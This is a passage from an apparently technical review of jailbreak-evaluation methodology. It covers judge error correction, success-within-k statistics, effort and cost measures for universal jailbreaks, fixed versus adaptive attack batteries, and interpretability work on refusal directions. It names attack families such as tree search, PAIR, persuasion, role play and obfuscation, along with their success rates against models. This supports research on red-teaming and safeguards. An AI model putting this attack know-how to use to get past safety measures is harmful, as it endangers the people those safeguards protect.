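The correction also becomes unstable when a judge is close to chance. A judge that labels 55% of a balanced sample correctly has a sensitivity only 10 points above its false-positive rate. The formula then divides by 0.10, so a 2-point error in the measured rate becomes a 20-point error in the estimate.

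Even with a better judge, uncertainty about its error rates matters. Suppose the log contains 500 role-play attempts and people relabel a random 100 of them. The corrected estimate has a standard error of about 5.4 percentage points, compared with 4.6 for the average of the 100 human labels, so in this case correcting the judge's labels is less precise than ignoring them.

A more efficient method uses the labels to estimate how often the accepted and rejected replies are real successes:

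estimated w(a) = accepted share × real share of accepted + rejected share × real share of rejected

For role play, this is 0.375 × 0.72 + 0.625 × 0.048 = 0.30, with a standard error of about 3.5 points. The same formula works if the tester labels equal numbers of accepted and rejected replies, as Timm and colleagues did, because it weights each group by its share of the full log. The Rogan–Gladen estimator is more useful when the labels come from a different set of attacks, provided the judge has the same error rates on both sets.

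A better judge would reduce the need for correction, but probably not remove it. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that judges remain inaccurate even after developers refine their instructions or train them on human labels.

### Changing the judge that gives the reward

Relabeling can correct the success rates in a log, but it can't change which attacks were tried. If false positives led the attacker to use role play in 90% of its attempts, the log will contain few attempts in other styles, however accurately people label them. To find out whether the attacker would have chosen differently, the tester has to run the attack again with another judge supplying the reward.

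The second judge should differ from the first in its instructions and scoring method as well as its underlying model. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six evaluators and found that their agreement with human labels varied widely even when they used the same language model.

Another option is to reward the attacker only when several judges agree. *MT-JailBench* (2026) rescored attacks by requiring three judges to agree, and success rates fell most for attacks that had originally used permissive judges. If three judges each had a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 15%, and their errors were independent, requiring all three to agree would cut the false-positive rate to 0.3% but also lower sensitivity to 73%.

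Judges tend to make the same mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, when all the other judges misjudged a reply, the remaining one usually did too. On several of the harmful requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong.

Developers can also block known ways of exploiting the reward. When Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red to get past refusals, they rejected attacks that already contained the forbidden content and only asked the target to transform it, for example by translating it. A judge might flag the reply as harmful even though the target had added nothing new. They also rejected attacks that didn't resemble a plausible conversation. Filters like these help only with exploits developers have anticipated.

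Nguyen and colleagues recommend using one judge to guide the attack and another to report the results. This makes the published success rates more credible, but the attacker's choices still depend on the first judge. A tester who wants to interpret those choices should run the attack several times with each judge, because even two runs with the same judge may favor different styles.

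## Exploration budget and the effort needed to succeed

Even with a perfect judge, a tester could get very different profiles of the same target by allowing ten tries per request instead of one, or by ending the run after a thousand attempts instead of ten thousand.

### Success within k tries

If each try on a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is

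ASR@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| Tries per request | Style that works 5% of the time | Style that works 20% of the time | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% | 15 points |
| 10 | 40% | 89% | 49 points |
| 50 | 92% | almost 100% | 8 points |

At one try, the second style succeeds four times as often as the first. At fifty tries, both break nearly everything.

A tester can solve the formula for p only if some requests remain unbroken. If an attack breaks all 100 requests in a test within 50 tries each, the result only rules out values of p below about 7%. Red-Bandit's results on GPT-3.5-turbo have a milder version of this problem. It broke 98.1% of the requests within ten tries, which requires a success rate of only about one in three per try if the requests are equally hard.

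Because requests usually differ in difficulty, two styles with the same success rate can have very different values of ASR@k. Suppose one style works 10% of the time on every request, while another always works on a tenth of the requests and never on the rest. Both have an ASR of 10% at one try, but at fifty tries the first reaches 99.5% and the second is still at 10%.

Chouldechova and colleagues saw a related effect in two Llama 2 models. They drew 49 replies to each of 100 harmful requests under each of 49 sampling settings. The success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% under most settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 replies rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed on any one draw, but more of the requests that had almost never succeeded now had a small chance on each draw. That small chance made at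 least one success in 49 draws likely.

Extra tries can even substitute for an attack style. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B up to 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of them succeeded at least once. In an earlier evaluation of 17 jailbreak methods on that model, the best method reached 88% with roughly 50 tries, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the two studies used different judges and many of the 160 requests were fairly harmless. Still, before crediting a style with an 80% success rate at 50 tries, a tester should check what rate the unmodified requests reach with the same number of tries.

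### How many attempts a comparison needs

The number of attempts needed to tell two styles apart depends mostly on the gap between their success rates. For a test at the 5% significance level with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the standard formula for the attempts needed with each style is

n = ( 1.96 √( 2 p̄ (1 − p̄) ) + 0.842 √( p₁ (1 − p₁) + p₂ (1 − p₂) ) )² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates and p̄ is their average.

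| True success rates | Attempts needed with each style |
|---|---|
| 50% and 70% | about 95 |
| 50% and 55% | about 1,570 |
| 0.5% and 1% | about 4,700 |

Detecting a gap a quarter as large takes about sixteen times as many attempts, the same square-root behavior as in Guo and colleagues' lower bound. The last row matters for well-defended models, where a tester can need thousands of attempts to notice that one style is twice as effective as another.

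An epsilon-greedy attacker with ten styles and ε = 0.1 makes about ten random attempts with each style in a run of 1,040. By the formula, even distinguishing a style that works half the time from one that always works would take 11 attempts with each. The leading style gets far more than ten, but even if the tester knew its rate to be exactly 50%, ten attempts with another style would reliably reveal a difference only if that style worked less than about 8% of the time or more than about 92%.

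Splitting the same 1,040 attempts evenly would give each style 104, enough to tell 50% from 70% but far too few to tell 50% from 55%. UCB would also gather enough data to tell 50% from 70%. If the best style led by 20 points, UCB would make about 300 attempts with it and 80 with each of the others.

These figures are for two styles chosen in advance. Ten styles make 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally effective, about two pairs would still differ significantly by chance. The simplest correction divides the significance level by 45. Distinguishing a 50% success rate from a 70% one then takes about 200 attempts per style instead of about 95.

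### What a log leaves out after the first success

When an attacker stops working on a request after its first success, the log has no record of whether the untried styles would also have worked. If the first style tried succeeded on every request, the target would appear to have only one weakness, however many it had.

The order in which an attacker tries styles matters too. Suppose an attacker always starts with role play and uses misspelling only when role play fails. Both styles always work on the same 40% of requests and work 5% of the time on the rest. Role play would have a success rate of 43% and misspelling only 5%, because misspelling is never tried on the easy requests. The two styles are equally effective, and collecting more data this way would only make the false difference look more certain.

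A style that the attacker never tried could have any success rate from 0 to 100%. A few failures narrow that range less than people tend to assume. After n failures and no successes, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is roughly 3/n once n is large. Ten straight failures leave open a success rate of up to 26%, and it takes about 300 to bring the limit down to 1%.

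In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, one-shot persuasion never succeeded against Fable 5 on about 300 requests concerning intellectual property. That result is compatible with a true success rate of up to 1%, which is higher than the 0.8% measured for the worst category under the same attack. Franco's tables rightly separate "not run" from a measured zero. Fable 5.1 was not tested on the static obfuscation templates, and the near-zero rates on the two older models make a low rate for Fable 5.1 likely but don't establish it.

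The alternative to stopping at a success is to stop when the estimate is precise enough. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a tool for this, optstop, designed for ordinary evaluations of what models can do. According to AISI's *Optimal stopping*, the tool stops sampling when the interval around an estimate is narrow enough or has stopped changing, and otherwise uses the full planned budget. In nine test settings on public benchmarks, it used 57% to 97% fewer runs than planned without affecting the scores.

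For red teaming, such a rule would allocate attempts very differently from a bandit, giving more of them to styles whose success rates are still uncertain. Rare successes are difficult to handle because the simplest textbook interval has zero width after five straight failures. A rule that used this interval would stop there and treat the style as harmless. AISI's tool requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, since one rare success may be what the test was meant to find. The tool also requires tasks in random order, and an attacker that always starts with role play doesn't meet that condition.

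### Counting tries until success

The number of tries an attacker needs can preserve differences that ASR@k loses. If each try has a constant chance p of working, the first success takes 1/p tries on average, so the styles that work 5% and 20% of the time take an average of 20 and 5 tries. This preserves the fourfold difference, provided the attacker always continues until a try succeeds.

Real attackers give up on some requests, and averaging over only the successful ones leaves out the tries spent on the rest. The table shows the effect of a limit of ten tries.

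| | Works 5% of the time | Works 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Requests broken within ten tries | 40% | 89% |
| Average tries, successful requests only | 5.1 | 3.8 |
| All tries divided by number of successes | 20 | 5 |

The average number of tries among successes makes the two styles look about equally easy because it leaves out the requests on which all ten tries failed. Dividing the total number of tries by the number of successes corrects this if every try has the same chance of success.

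The cost per success can depend on the budget limit. On difficult challenges from tests of model capability, AISI found that cost per success first fell and then rose as the budget grew. Very small budgets produce few successes, and very large ones mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that higher limits also changed how fast the frontier appeared to move. Neither result is about jailbreaks, but a jailbreak search has the same kind of limit, and an effort figure is hard to interpret without knowing that limit.

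### How hard HackAgent had to work

Franco directly studied how much effort an attacker needs to succeed, using HackAgent, an open-source toolkit that runs an attacker model against a target and logs every attempt. The first version of the study, from June 2026, covered Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Three judge models (Qwen3.7 Max, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT 5.5) reviewed every apparent success, and Franco counted those that at least two judges confirmed.

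The later revision replaced this panel with the five-judge one described earlier, partly because one of the three judges had confirmed 99–100% of the replies it reviewed. Nearly every reply therefore needed approval from only one of the other two judges.

| Attack family | Effort allowed | Opus 4.8, three judges → five | Fable 5, three judges → five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search (TAP) | 3 steps | 11.5% → 8.5% | 6.1% → 5.0% |
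| Iterative refinement (PAIR) | up to 12 iterations across 8 parallel streams | 8.0% → 7.7% | 4.3% → 4.7% |
| One-shot persuasion | 1 rewrite, no feedback | 3.7% → 3.0% | 0.5% → 0.4% |
| Static obfuscation | 6 fixed templates, each a separate attempt | 0.18% → 0.17% | 0.04% → 0.04% |

The PAIR figures cover only some of the harm categories, and a different set for each model.

Differences in effort account for part of the spread between rows. Against Opus 4.8, tree search has 50 times the success rate of static obfuscation per attempt. But obfuscation made six attempts at each request, and with 80 successes it succeeded on at most 80 of the 7,826 requests, or 1.0%. Per request, tree search's success rate is therefore at least eight times as high, though possibly much less than 50 times.

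According to Franco, successes come early, usually within one or two refinement steps, and further iterations gain the attacker little. In the tree searches against Fable 5, 247 of the 477 successes under the original panel came at the first of three steps. The other two steps added 230 between them, even though a later step can send more prompts than the first. If they had been as productive as the first, they would have added about 470.

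The decline is real, but "within one or two steps" makes it sound steeper than it is. With a limit of three steps, about two-thirds of the successes would fall in the first two even if every step worked equally well. The searches also can't show what later steps would have done. Franco infers that the models' deeper refusal behavior is stable. The decline could also mean that the easy requests succeeded first and left the hard ones, or that this attacker model soon stopped producing new approaches.

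For PAIR, the early successes may partly reflect the stopping rule. The search ends when a fast scorer, which steers the attack, flags a success, and a panel reviews the flag only afterward. On Opus 4.8, Franco's five-judge panel confirmed just 15.5% of the flagged attempts. With 333 confirmed successes, the scorer must have flagged about 2,150 of the 4,346 searches, and the panel rejected about 1,800 of those. If each flag ended its search, roughly two searches in five stopped on a false alarm with some of their budget unused. Some of them might have succeeded later, in which case the measured success rate of 7.7% would be too low and late successes would be missing from the log for reasons unrelated to the target.

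The attacker's budget can also change which attack looks strongest. Against Fable 5.1, a single persuasive rewrite succeeded on 7.6% of the requests, while tree search succeeded on about 4.7% after its first step and 8.75% when complete. A tester would therefore report persuasion as this model's main weakness on a small budget, but tree search on a larger one. Against Fable 5, tree search was well ahead from the first step.

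### Expert hours

AISI measures effort by how long its specialists take to find a universal jailbreak. Such a jailbreak works across a range of malicious requests and draws out answers about as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. The 40-fold difference mentioned earlier comes from two of these tests, both on requests about biological misuse. AISI reported in December 2025 that finding a jailbreak took 10 minutes for the first model and more than 7 hours for the second.

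The two times measure somewhat different work. A publicly known attack succeeded against the first model, so the 10 minutes exclude the time its inventor spent developing it. The second model required a new attack. Once somebody publishes that attack, the next team might need only 10 minutes to succeed against the second model too, even though the model hasn't changed.

Each model also has only one recorded time. If discoveries came at random at a constant average rate, single observations of 10 minutes and 7 hours would be compatible with a true ratio from about 1 to 1,600. Expert search is probably more regular than that, and the second model was very likely better defended, but the ratio of about 40 is very uncertain. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on this work at AISI, Davies calls attack time "a pretty rough metric" and says the team is working on better ones.

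More recently, according to the security vendor Penligent's account of the system card for OpenAI's GPT-5.6, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI then reproduced and mitigated those attacks, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

OpenAI also used more than 700,000 Nvidia A100-equivalent GPU hours, or about 80 years on a single chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. This figure measures how thoroughly the company searched. To measure how difficult the jailbreaks were to find, a tester would also need to know how many the search found and how long each one took. Even then, there is no fixed rate for converting GPU hours into hours of expert work.

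### Bounds on difficulty

A successful attack puts an upper bound on the effort needed to break a model. If a team at AISI breaks a model in 7 hours, then 7 hours is enough for a team with the same skill, access and prior knowledge, though much less may have been enough. This bound is solid evidence regardless of why the attack worked.

A failed attack gives a lower bound on the effort needed to succeed, but only for the attacker that failed. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. AISI's experts, however, needed only hours in some rounds. The results are compatible because AISI was attacking versions that OpenAI then patched, and its experts could invent attacks that an automated suite didn't contain. A developer who treated FAR.AI's result as a minimum for all attackers would be overconfident.

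Neither kind of bound identifies the attack styles that a model is weak against. For example, an attacker might pick one of ten styles at random for each try against two models. Model X fails 20% of the time under role play and never under the other nine styles, while model Y fails 2% of the time under all ten. Each try has a 2% chance of success on either model, so both take 50 tries on average, with the same spread around that average. Fixing the weakness to role play would make X safe from this attacker but would barely help Y.

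Measuring effort separately for each style would distinguish X from Y, though it would again require enough attempts with every style. The same approach works for topics. Davies describes a single model that took about 5 hours to break on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other kinds of harm. A developer can use a gap that large to identify the topics that lack protection.

The time needed to find a jailbreak doesn't show which part of the system is responsible. Davies attributes the difference to companies' investment in defending a narrow set of requests, and AISI notes that some safeguards, such as separate monitoring models, may cover only one category. Both explanations rely on knowledge of how the systems are built. The same 5 hours could result from a well-trained model with no monitor or from a poorly trained one behind a good monitor. A universal jailbreak can also take a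 long time to find even when some requests need no effort. AISI found that, even within a single category of misuse, models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

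## Comparison with fixed and randomised behavioural tests

Many of the biases in an attack log arise because earlier results determine which attacks come next. A tester can avoid these biases by choosing every attack before seeing any results. In a fixed battery, the tester applies each attack style to each request and runs the same attacks on every target. If attacks combine several techniques and there are too many combinations to run, the tester draws a random sample of them.

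Random combination makes it possible to estimate a technique's marginal lift:

lift(j) = success rate of attacks with technique j − success rate of attacks without it

If chance alone determines which attacks include a technique, the attacks with and without it have the same mix of other techniques on average. Any systematic difference in success therefore comes from the technique. This isn't true of an adaptive log, where a technique tried only after others have failed is used mostly on hard requests.

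Marginal lift averages a technique's effect over everything else in the attacks, so a technique with a small lift can still be strong in one combination. Suppose a persona adds 20 percentage points to the success rate of one basic attack and nothing to 22 others. If all 23 are equally common, the persona's lift is about 0.9 points.

### MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark

*AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) describes version 0.5 of a fixed battery of jailbreak tests built by the industry consortium MLCommons, and reports results for 39 open-weight text models. Each model first receives 1,200 unmodified requests in 12 hazard categories as a baseline. It then receives every request again under each of 19 tactics, such as role play, misdirection and translation. With 1,200 requests per tactic, the sampling error in each success rate is less than 3 percentage points either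 way.

On average, the share of safe replies fell from 79.9% without attacks to 60.1% with them. The size of the drop is a poor guide to which categories models handle worst. Sexual content had the smallest drop, 6 points, but also the lowest share of safe replies under attack, 53%, because many models answered those requests without any jailbreak. Hate had the largest drop, 26 points, but still had a higher share of safe replies under attack than most categories.

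The effect of a tactic varied greatly between models. Seventeen of the 19 tactics cut the share of safe replies by more than 30 percentage points on at least one model and raised it on at least one other. This is good evidence that models have different weaknesses, since every model received the same attacks. Goel and colleagues note that some of the increases in safe replies may mean only that the attack confused the model. They also withhold the names of the tactics and models, so readers can't tell which tactics each model is weak to.

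The results of a fixed battery still depend on the judge's accuracy. In a check on attacked prompts, the judge wrongly flagged 29.7% of safe replies and missed 17.1% of unsafe ones. If those rates held throughout the attack phase, the true share of unsafe replies under attack would be about 19%, not the measured 40%. The judge flagged only 20% of the replies to unmodified requests, so it must wrongly flag a smaller share of safe replies there, and much of the average drop could come from this difference in accuracy. However, the sample used for the check may have been unusually hard.

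The overall score also depends on which tactics are in the battery. Each counts equally, so adding weak tactics makes every model look safer. In *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) propose a more systematic selection for later versions. They classify attacks by how the prompt manipulates the model, place each prompt in exactly one category, and sample evenly across the main families. They also recommend using several variants of a mechanism where necessary, because a tester with only one role-play template would measure the strength of that template more than the model's weakness to role play.

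Fixed tests remain common for new models. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines four public evaluations with a new test of whether models still refuse under common adversarial techniques.

### FAR.AI's random and expert attacks

For FAR.AI's leaderboard, Timm and colleagues assembled attacks from 67 techniques: 23 core strategies that carry the harmful request, 21 additions such as a persona, 17 transformations such as encoding the text, and six follow-up messages. Each attack has one core strategy, any number of additions, at most one transformation and at most one follow-up. These rules allow more than 100 million combinations.

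The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer composed another 500. Both sets cover the core strategies roughly evenly. They ran all 1,500 attacks on four models, using requests on five topics: chemistry, biology, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and cyber. To save money, they dropped weak attacks early, separately for each model and topic.

| Stage | Requests per topic | Success rate needed |
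|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 50% |
| 2 | 24 others | 50% |
| 3 | 72, the full set | 75% |

An attack that passes all three stages is a universal jailbreak for that model and topic. The early stages probably discard few of these, since an attack that works 75% of the time would pass the first stage 97% of the time. The full set includes the 32 requests from the earlier stages, so the final success rates of attacks near the 75% threshold may be slightly too high.

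The counts below include every attack that was universal in at least one topic.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if any exist |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if any exist |

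On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal in some topic, compared with 6% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 2%. The models ranked in the same order on both sets of attacks, but a tester with only the random set would have greatly underestimated how easily a skilled person could break the two weaker models.

Many jailbreaks could remain undiscovered even when 1,000 random attacks all fail. The 95% upper limit on the share of combinations that succeed is then 0.3%, which in a space of 100 million could be as many as 300,000 universal jailbreaks.

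Random search also found no universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The judge's errors may partly explain this, since it missed a third of the biology successes in its validation sample. At that rate, an attack that worked on every request would score about 67% and fail the final stage. But the same judge accepted ten of the expert's attacks as universal biology jailbreaks on the earlier Grok 4.3. The defenses also seem stronger for biology. Even without a jailbreak, filters blocked more than 80% of biology requests to Grok 4.5 and 97% or more of those to Gemini before the model answered.

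### Two estimates of cost

Each cost in the table is the money spent on an attack campaign divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. That number includes attacks that are universal in only one topic, and none were universal in biology, so *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* is wrong to describe $58 as enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that works across every topic.

Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost for an attacker who needs only one jailbreak. This attacker tests each candidate on eight requests, confirms the promising ones on 103, and stops at the first that passes. The expected cost is

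cost = c × (8 + 95s) × (N / W) × R

Here c is the average price of an attempt, s is the share of candidates that pass the first test, N is the number of candidates, and W is the number expected to pass both tests. R is 1 if the successful attacks share no techniques and rises as they become more alike, because ten versions of one idea are harder to find than ten different ideas. If 10% of candidates passed the first test, 2% passed both and R were 1.5, the attacker would need about 1,300 attempts.

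Both estimates rank the models in the same order, but which topic looks weakest depends on how cost is defined. Cyber is Grok 4.5's weakest topic by average cost, at $24 per jailbreak. By the second estimate, cyber is the most expensive of the four topics where random search succeeded, at $206, and chemistry is the cheapest, at $102. Timm and colleagues don't explain the reversal. The successful cyber attacks may have had more techniques in common, or more of them may have barely reached the 75% threshold, which raises the second estimate.

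### The expert's choices and the measured lift

FAR.AI's results allow a direct comparison between an attacker's choices and the measured effect of each technique. For ten of the techniques, Timm and colleagues show how often the expert used each one and its lift in the random set. The expert used five of these far more often than random selection did, and all five had a positive lift. The expert never used the other five, and their lifts were negligible or negative.

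If usage were unrelated to lift, and each lift were equally likely to be positive or not, the chance of such a perfect split would be about one in a thousand. That is encouraging, provided the researchers picked the ten techniques by usage and not by lift. However, the ten are extreme cases among the 44 techniques whose use the expert could vary freely. A correlation across all 44 would show whether the expert's preferences also matched smaller differences in lift.

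The expert's choices can't show any one model's weaknesses, because every model received the same 500 attacks. If we interpreted the shares as Ziakas and colleagues interpret Red-Bandit's frequencies, we would conclude that Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.5 have identical weaknesses. Yet these attacks produced no universal jailbreaks on Fable 5 and 385 on Grok 4.5. The shares reflect the red-teamer's experience of which techniques tend to work on models in general, except for the core strategies, which each had a fixed, equal share.

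Lift can differ between targets, so it can contribute to a profile. When Timm and colleagues calculated it separately for Grok and Gemini in each topic, three of the techniques they plotted helped in almost every combination of model and topic, while three others had mixed effects. A tester who had only the expert's usage shares couldn't distinguish a technique that works on both models across topics from one that works well on a single model.

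Estimates of lift can be imprecise, however. Suppose the success rates of the 1,000 random attacks on one model have a standard deviation of 20 points. For a technique used in half the attacks, the lift would have a standard error of about 1.3 points. With 17 transformations and at most one per attack, a typical transformation appears in at most 59 attacks, and the standard error of its lift would be about 2.7 points. The plotted lifts are only a few points, so many differences between techniques or targets would be hard to detect.

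Small lifts are also compatible with the expert's much higher success rate. Most random attacks fail no matter which technique is added, so the average effect of any single technique is low. The expert left out techniques that interfere and combined ones that work well together.

### Agreement between random and expert results

Timm and colleagues also compared the average success rates of the random and expert attacks on Grok and Gemini in each of the five topics. Across these ten pairs of model and topic, the random and expert success rates had a Spearman correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. The researchers conclude that the expert made attacks more effective against weak points that random search already exposes, and didn't find qualitatively different vulnerabilities.

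This result is useful for building tests with few resources, because it suggests that random attacks can show where a more skilled attacker would succeed most often. But it doesn't support drawing conclusions from an attacker's choices. The correlation is between two sets of success rates, and neither set of attacks adapted to the target. Both also used the same 67 techniques, so the expert had little opportunity to find a different kind of vulnerability.

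The two sets also share a judge and a pool of requests. If the judge misses more successes in biology, or the chemistry requests are easier, both sets will show the same pattern even if the target is equally vulnerable in every topic.

Differences between the two models could also produce much of the correlation. Suppose attacks from both sets succeeded more often on Grok than on Gemini in every topic, but the order of topics within each model was random. The expected correlation across the ten pairs would be 0.76. If biology were the best-defended topic on both models under both sets, and Grok were weaker than Gemini in the other four, the expected correlation would be 0.87. The correlation would then reach 0.93 or higher about 18% of the time, even if the order of the other four topics within each model was random.

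The result is therefore good evidence that random and expert attacks agree on large differences, but weak evidence that they agree on a detailed profile. Calculating the correlation separately for each model would remove the difference between models, but five topics are very few for a correlation. Testing more models would help if some of the attacks succeeded against them.

### Weaknesses that fixed tests miss

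The main argument for adaptive attackers is that they can find weaknesses nobody included in the test. For example, early GPT-Red discovered a new class of attack, which a fixed battery written earlier couldn't have contained. An adaptive attacker can also find a rare combination of known techniques that a random sample would probably miss.

Timm and colleagues exclude attacks that repeatedly query the target to find a successful prompt, because running them at this scale would have been too expensive. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* accordingly calls its results "a floor, not a clean bill of health". Timm and colleagues acknowledge that these attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. The exclusion therefore matters most for the two models with no universal jailbreaks, and AISI's experts did break pre-launch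 versions of GPT-5.6.

Leaving out a type of attack can change how models compare with each other, as well as the overall success rate. According to Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026), success rates for single-turn and multi-turn attacks differed by 55 points on Gemini 3 Pro, and by 35 points in the opposite direction on Nova Lite. A test battery with only single-turn attacks could therefore rank two models in the wrong order, however many requests it used.

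Fixed attacks also become outdated because developers patch their models against widely shared prompts. Timm and colleagues therefore adapted published techniques instead of copying the original wording. A low success rate on an old set of attacks may mean that the developer blocked those prompts without fixing the underlying weakness. Keeping the attacks private delays this problem, but then outsiders can't inspect them.

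### Replaying discovered attacks

A tester can combine the strengths of both approaches by replaying attacks. Adaptive attackers first search for successful prompts, and the tester then runs every prompt on every target the same number of times. The fixed comparison then covers any new weaknesses the search found.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* tests new models with attacks from public red-teaming competitions. Its chemical-weapons benchmark covers 54 models and reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds, which was 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Because the set of attacks is fixed, the difference can't be due to an attacker searching harder against one of the models. The set may still be biased against some models, depending on which ones the competitors originally broke.

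A successful replay is strong evidence that a weakness has persisted. *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that a public jailbreak written for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's predecessor worked unchanged on the new model. A failed replay is much weaker evidence of safety. For example, nearly all the prompts that Samvelyan and colleagues found by searching against Mistral 7B failed on Llama 2, but a search against Llama 2 itself succeeded.

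Attacks used to compare two models shouldn't all come from a search against one of them. Suppose attacks found on model X succeed 80% of the time on X and 30% on Y, while attacks found on Y succeed 60% of the time on X and 70% on Y. With only X's attacks, X looks 50 points weaker than Y. With only Y's attacks, Y looks 10 points weaker than X. Averaging both sets makes X look 20 points weaker, which is a fairer comparison if the two searches had the same attacker and budget. The tester should also replay the attacks with new requests, because attacks selected for succeeding on one set of requests will usually do worse on others.

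Fixed tests can provide a baseline for adaptive attacks too. Timm and colleagues sent each of their 360 requests to the models ten times without a jailbreak. Grok 4.5 complied at least once with 15 of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol with one each, and Claude Fable 5 with none. Unlike a log that contains only attacks, these results rule out the possibility that the attacks on Grok and Gemini succeeded mainly on requests the models would have answered anyway.

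A fixed battery of tests can also check whether the styles a bandit attacker favors are the ones that work best on the target. The tester measures each style's success rate separately, using the same attacker model, requests and judge, and checks whether the favored styles have the highest rates, as Shukla and colleagues did for EXP3.

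## Comparison with evidence from inside the model

Researchers can't learn why a target fails from prompts and replies alone, whether the attacks are fixed or adaptive. If the model's weights are available, they can also examine the numbers it computes while it reads a prompt. They can then get the kind of evidence that a claim about causes needs by changing those numbers and seeing whether the model starts or stops refusing.

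### From activations to a cause

A language model processes a prompt in layers. After each layer it holds a list of numbers for every token, called an activation, and in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model each list has 4,096 numbers. A typical analysis has four steps:

1. Record the activations at a chosen layer and token, both for requests the model refuses and for requests it answers.
2. Find something that separates the two groups.
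3. Check that it also separates requests that played no part in step 2.
4. Strengthen or weaken it while the model runs, and see whether refusals become more or less common.

The simplest choice in step 2 is the difference between the two averages, which *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) writes as

r = average of h(x) over refused requests − average of h(x) over answered requests

where h(x) is the activation on request x. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, averaging (5, 2) on refused requests and (1, 2) on answered ones. Then r is (4, 0), so only the first number separates the groups. If adding role play to a refused request moved its activation to (2, 6), the first number would now be close to the average for answered requests.

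Step 4 is needed because separation is only a correlation. Refused requests mention weapons and fraud more often than answered ones, so r might reflect the topic. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (*Understanding Jailbreak Success*, 2024) reduced this problem in their search for a harmfulness direction. They had a language model rewrite each harmful request as a harmless one with mostly the same words, then compared the pairs.

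Interventions also need controls. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that probing and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper recommends testing each explanation against explicit alternatives.

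### After the single refusal direction

In 2024, the evidence seemed to point to a very simple mechanism for refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) computed one direction for each of several chat models by subtracting the model's average activations on harmless requests from its average activations on harmful ones. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but they often complied when this direction was removed from their activations. When it was added, they refused harmless requests. If refusal really depended on one number, the activations' component along this direction, an attack style would work to the extent that it lowered that number, and a weakness profile would have little else to describe.

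Two later studies, both from 2025 and summarized in *Minionese* (2026), complicate this. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, at different tokens, so a jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. Two styles could therefore get a model to comply with the same request in different ways, and a developer might need a different fix for each.

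*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals of overly vague requests. Each kind had its own direction, but strengthening any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper attributes these results to a shared core of features, plus category-specific features that shape how the model words its refusal.

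In November 2026, *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* reported a more selective effect in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Removing features aligned with a category reduced refusal in that category. A model could therefore be weak on one kind of request and strong on another for internal reasons, which would not be possible if a single direction controlled all refusals.

### Probes that predict success

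A direction that controls refusal doesn't necessarily predict which attacks will work. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024), Kirch, Weisser and colleagues applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and ran the resulting prompts on five open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They then trained probes, small classifiers that read the activation at the prompt's last token, to predict whether each attack would succeed.

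On attack methods in the training data, the probes were right more than 80% of the time for three of the models and at least 70% for the other two. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The researchers also trained probes without one of the ten most successful methods and tested them on that method. Accuracy then averaged less than 70% on most models and was often worse than guessing. The exception was a Mistral model without explicit safety training.

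Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit different features. That may be right, but the probes could also have learned to recognize the attack methods. Suppose one method works on 80% of requests and another on 20%. A probe that can only tell the two apart would predict success for the first and failure for the second, and would be right 80% of the time. It would have no basis for predicting the success of an unfamiliar method. Success rates varied widely between methods. On Qwen-2.5-7B, for example, the median was 10% and the maximum was above 60%. A baseline given only the method's name would show how much of the probes' accuracy comes from recognizing the method.

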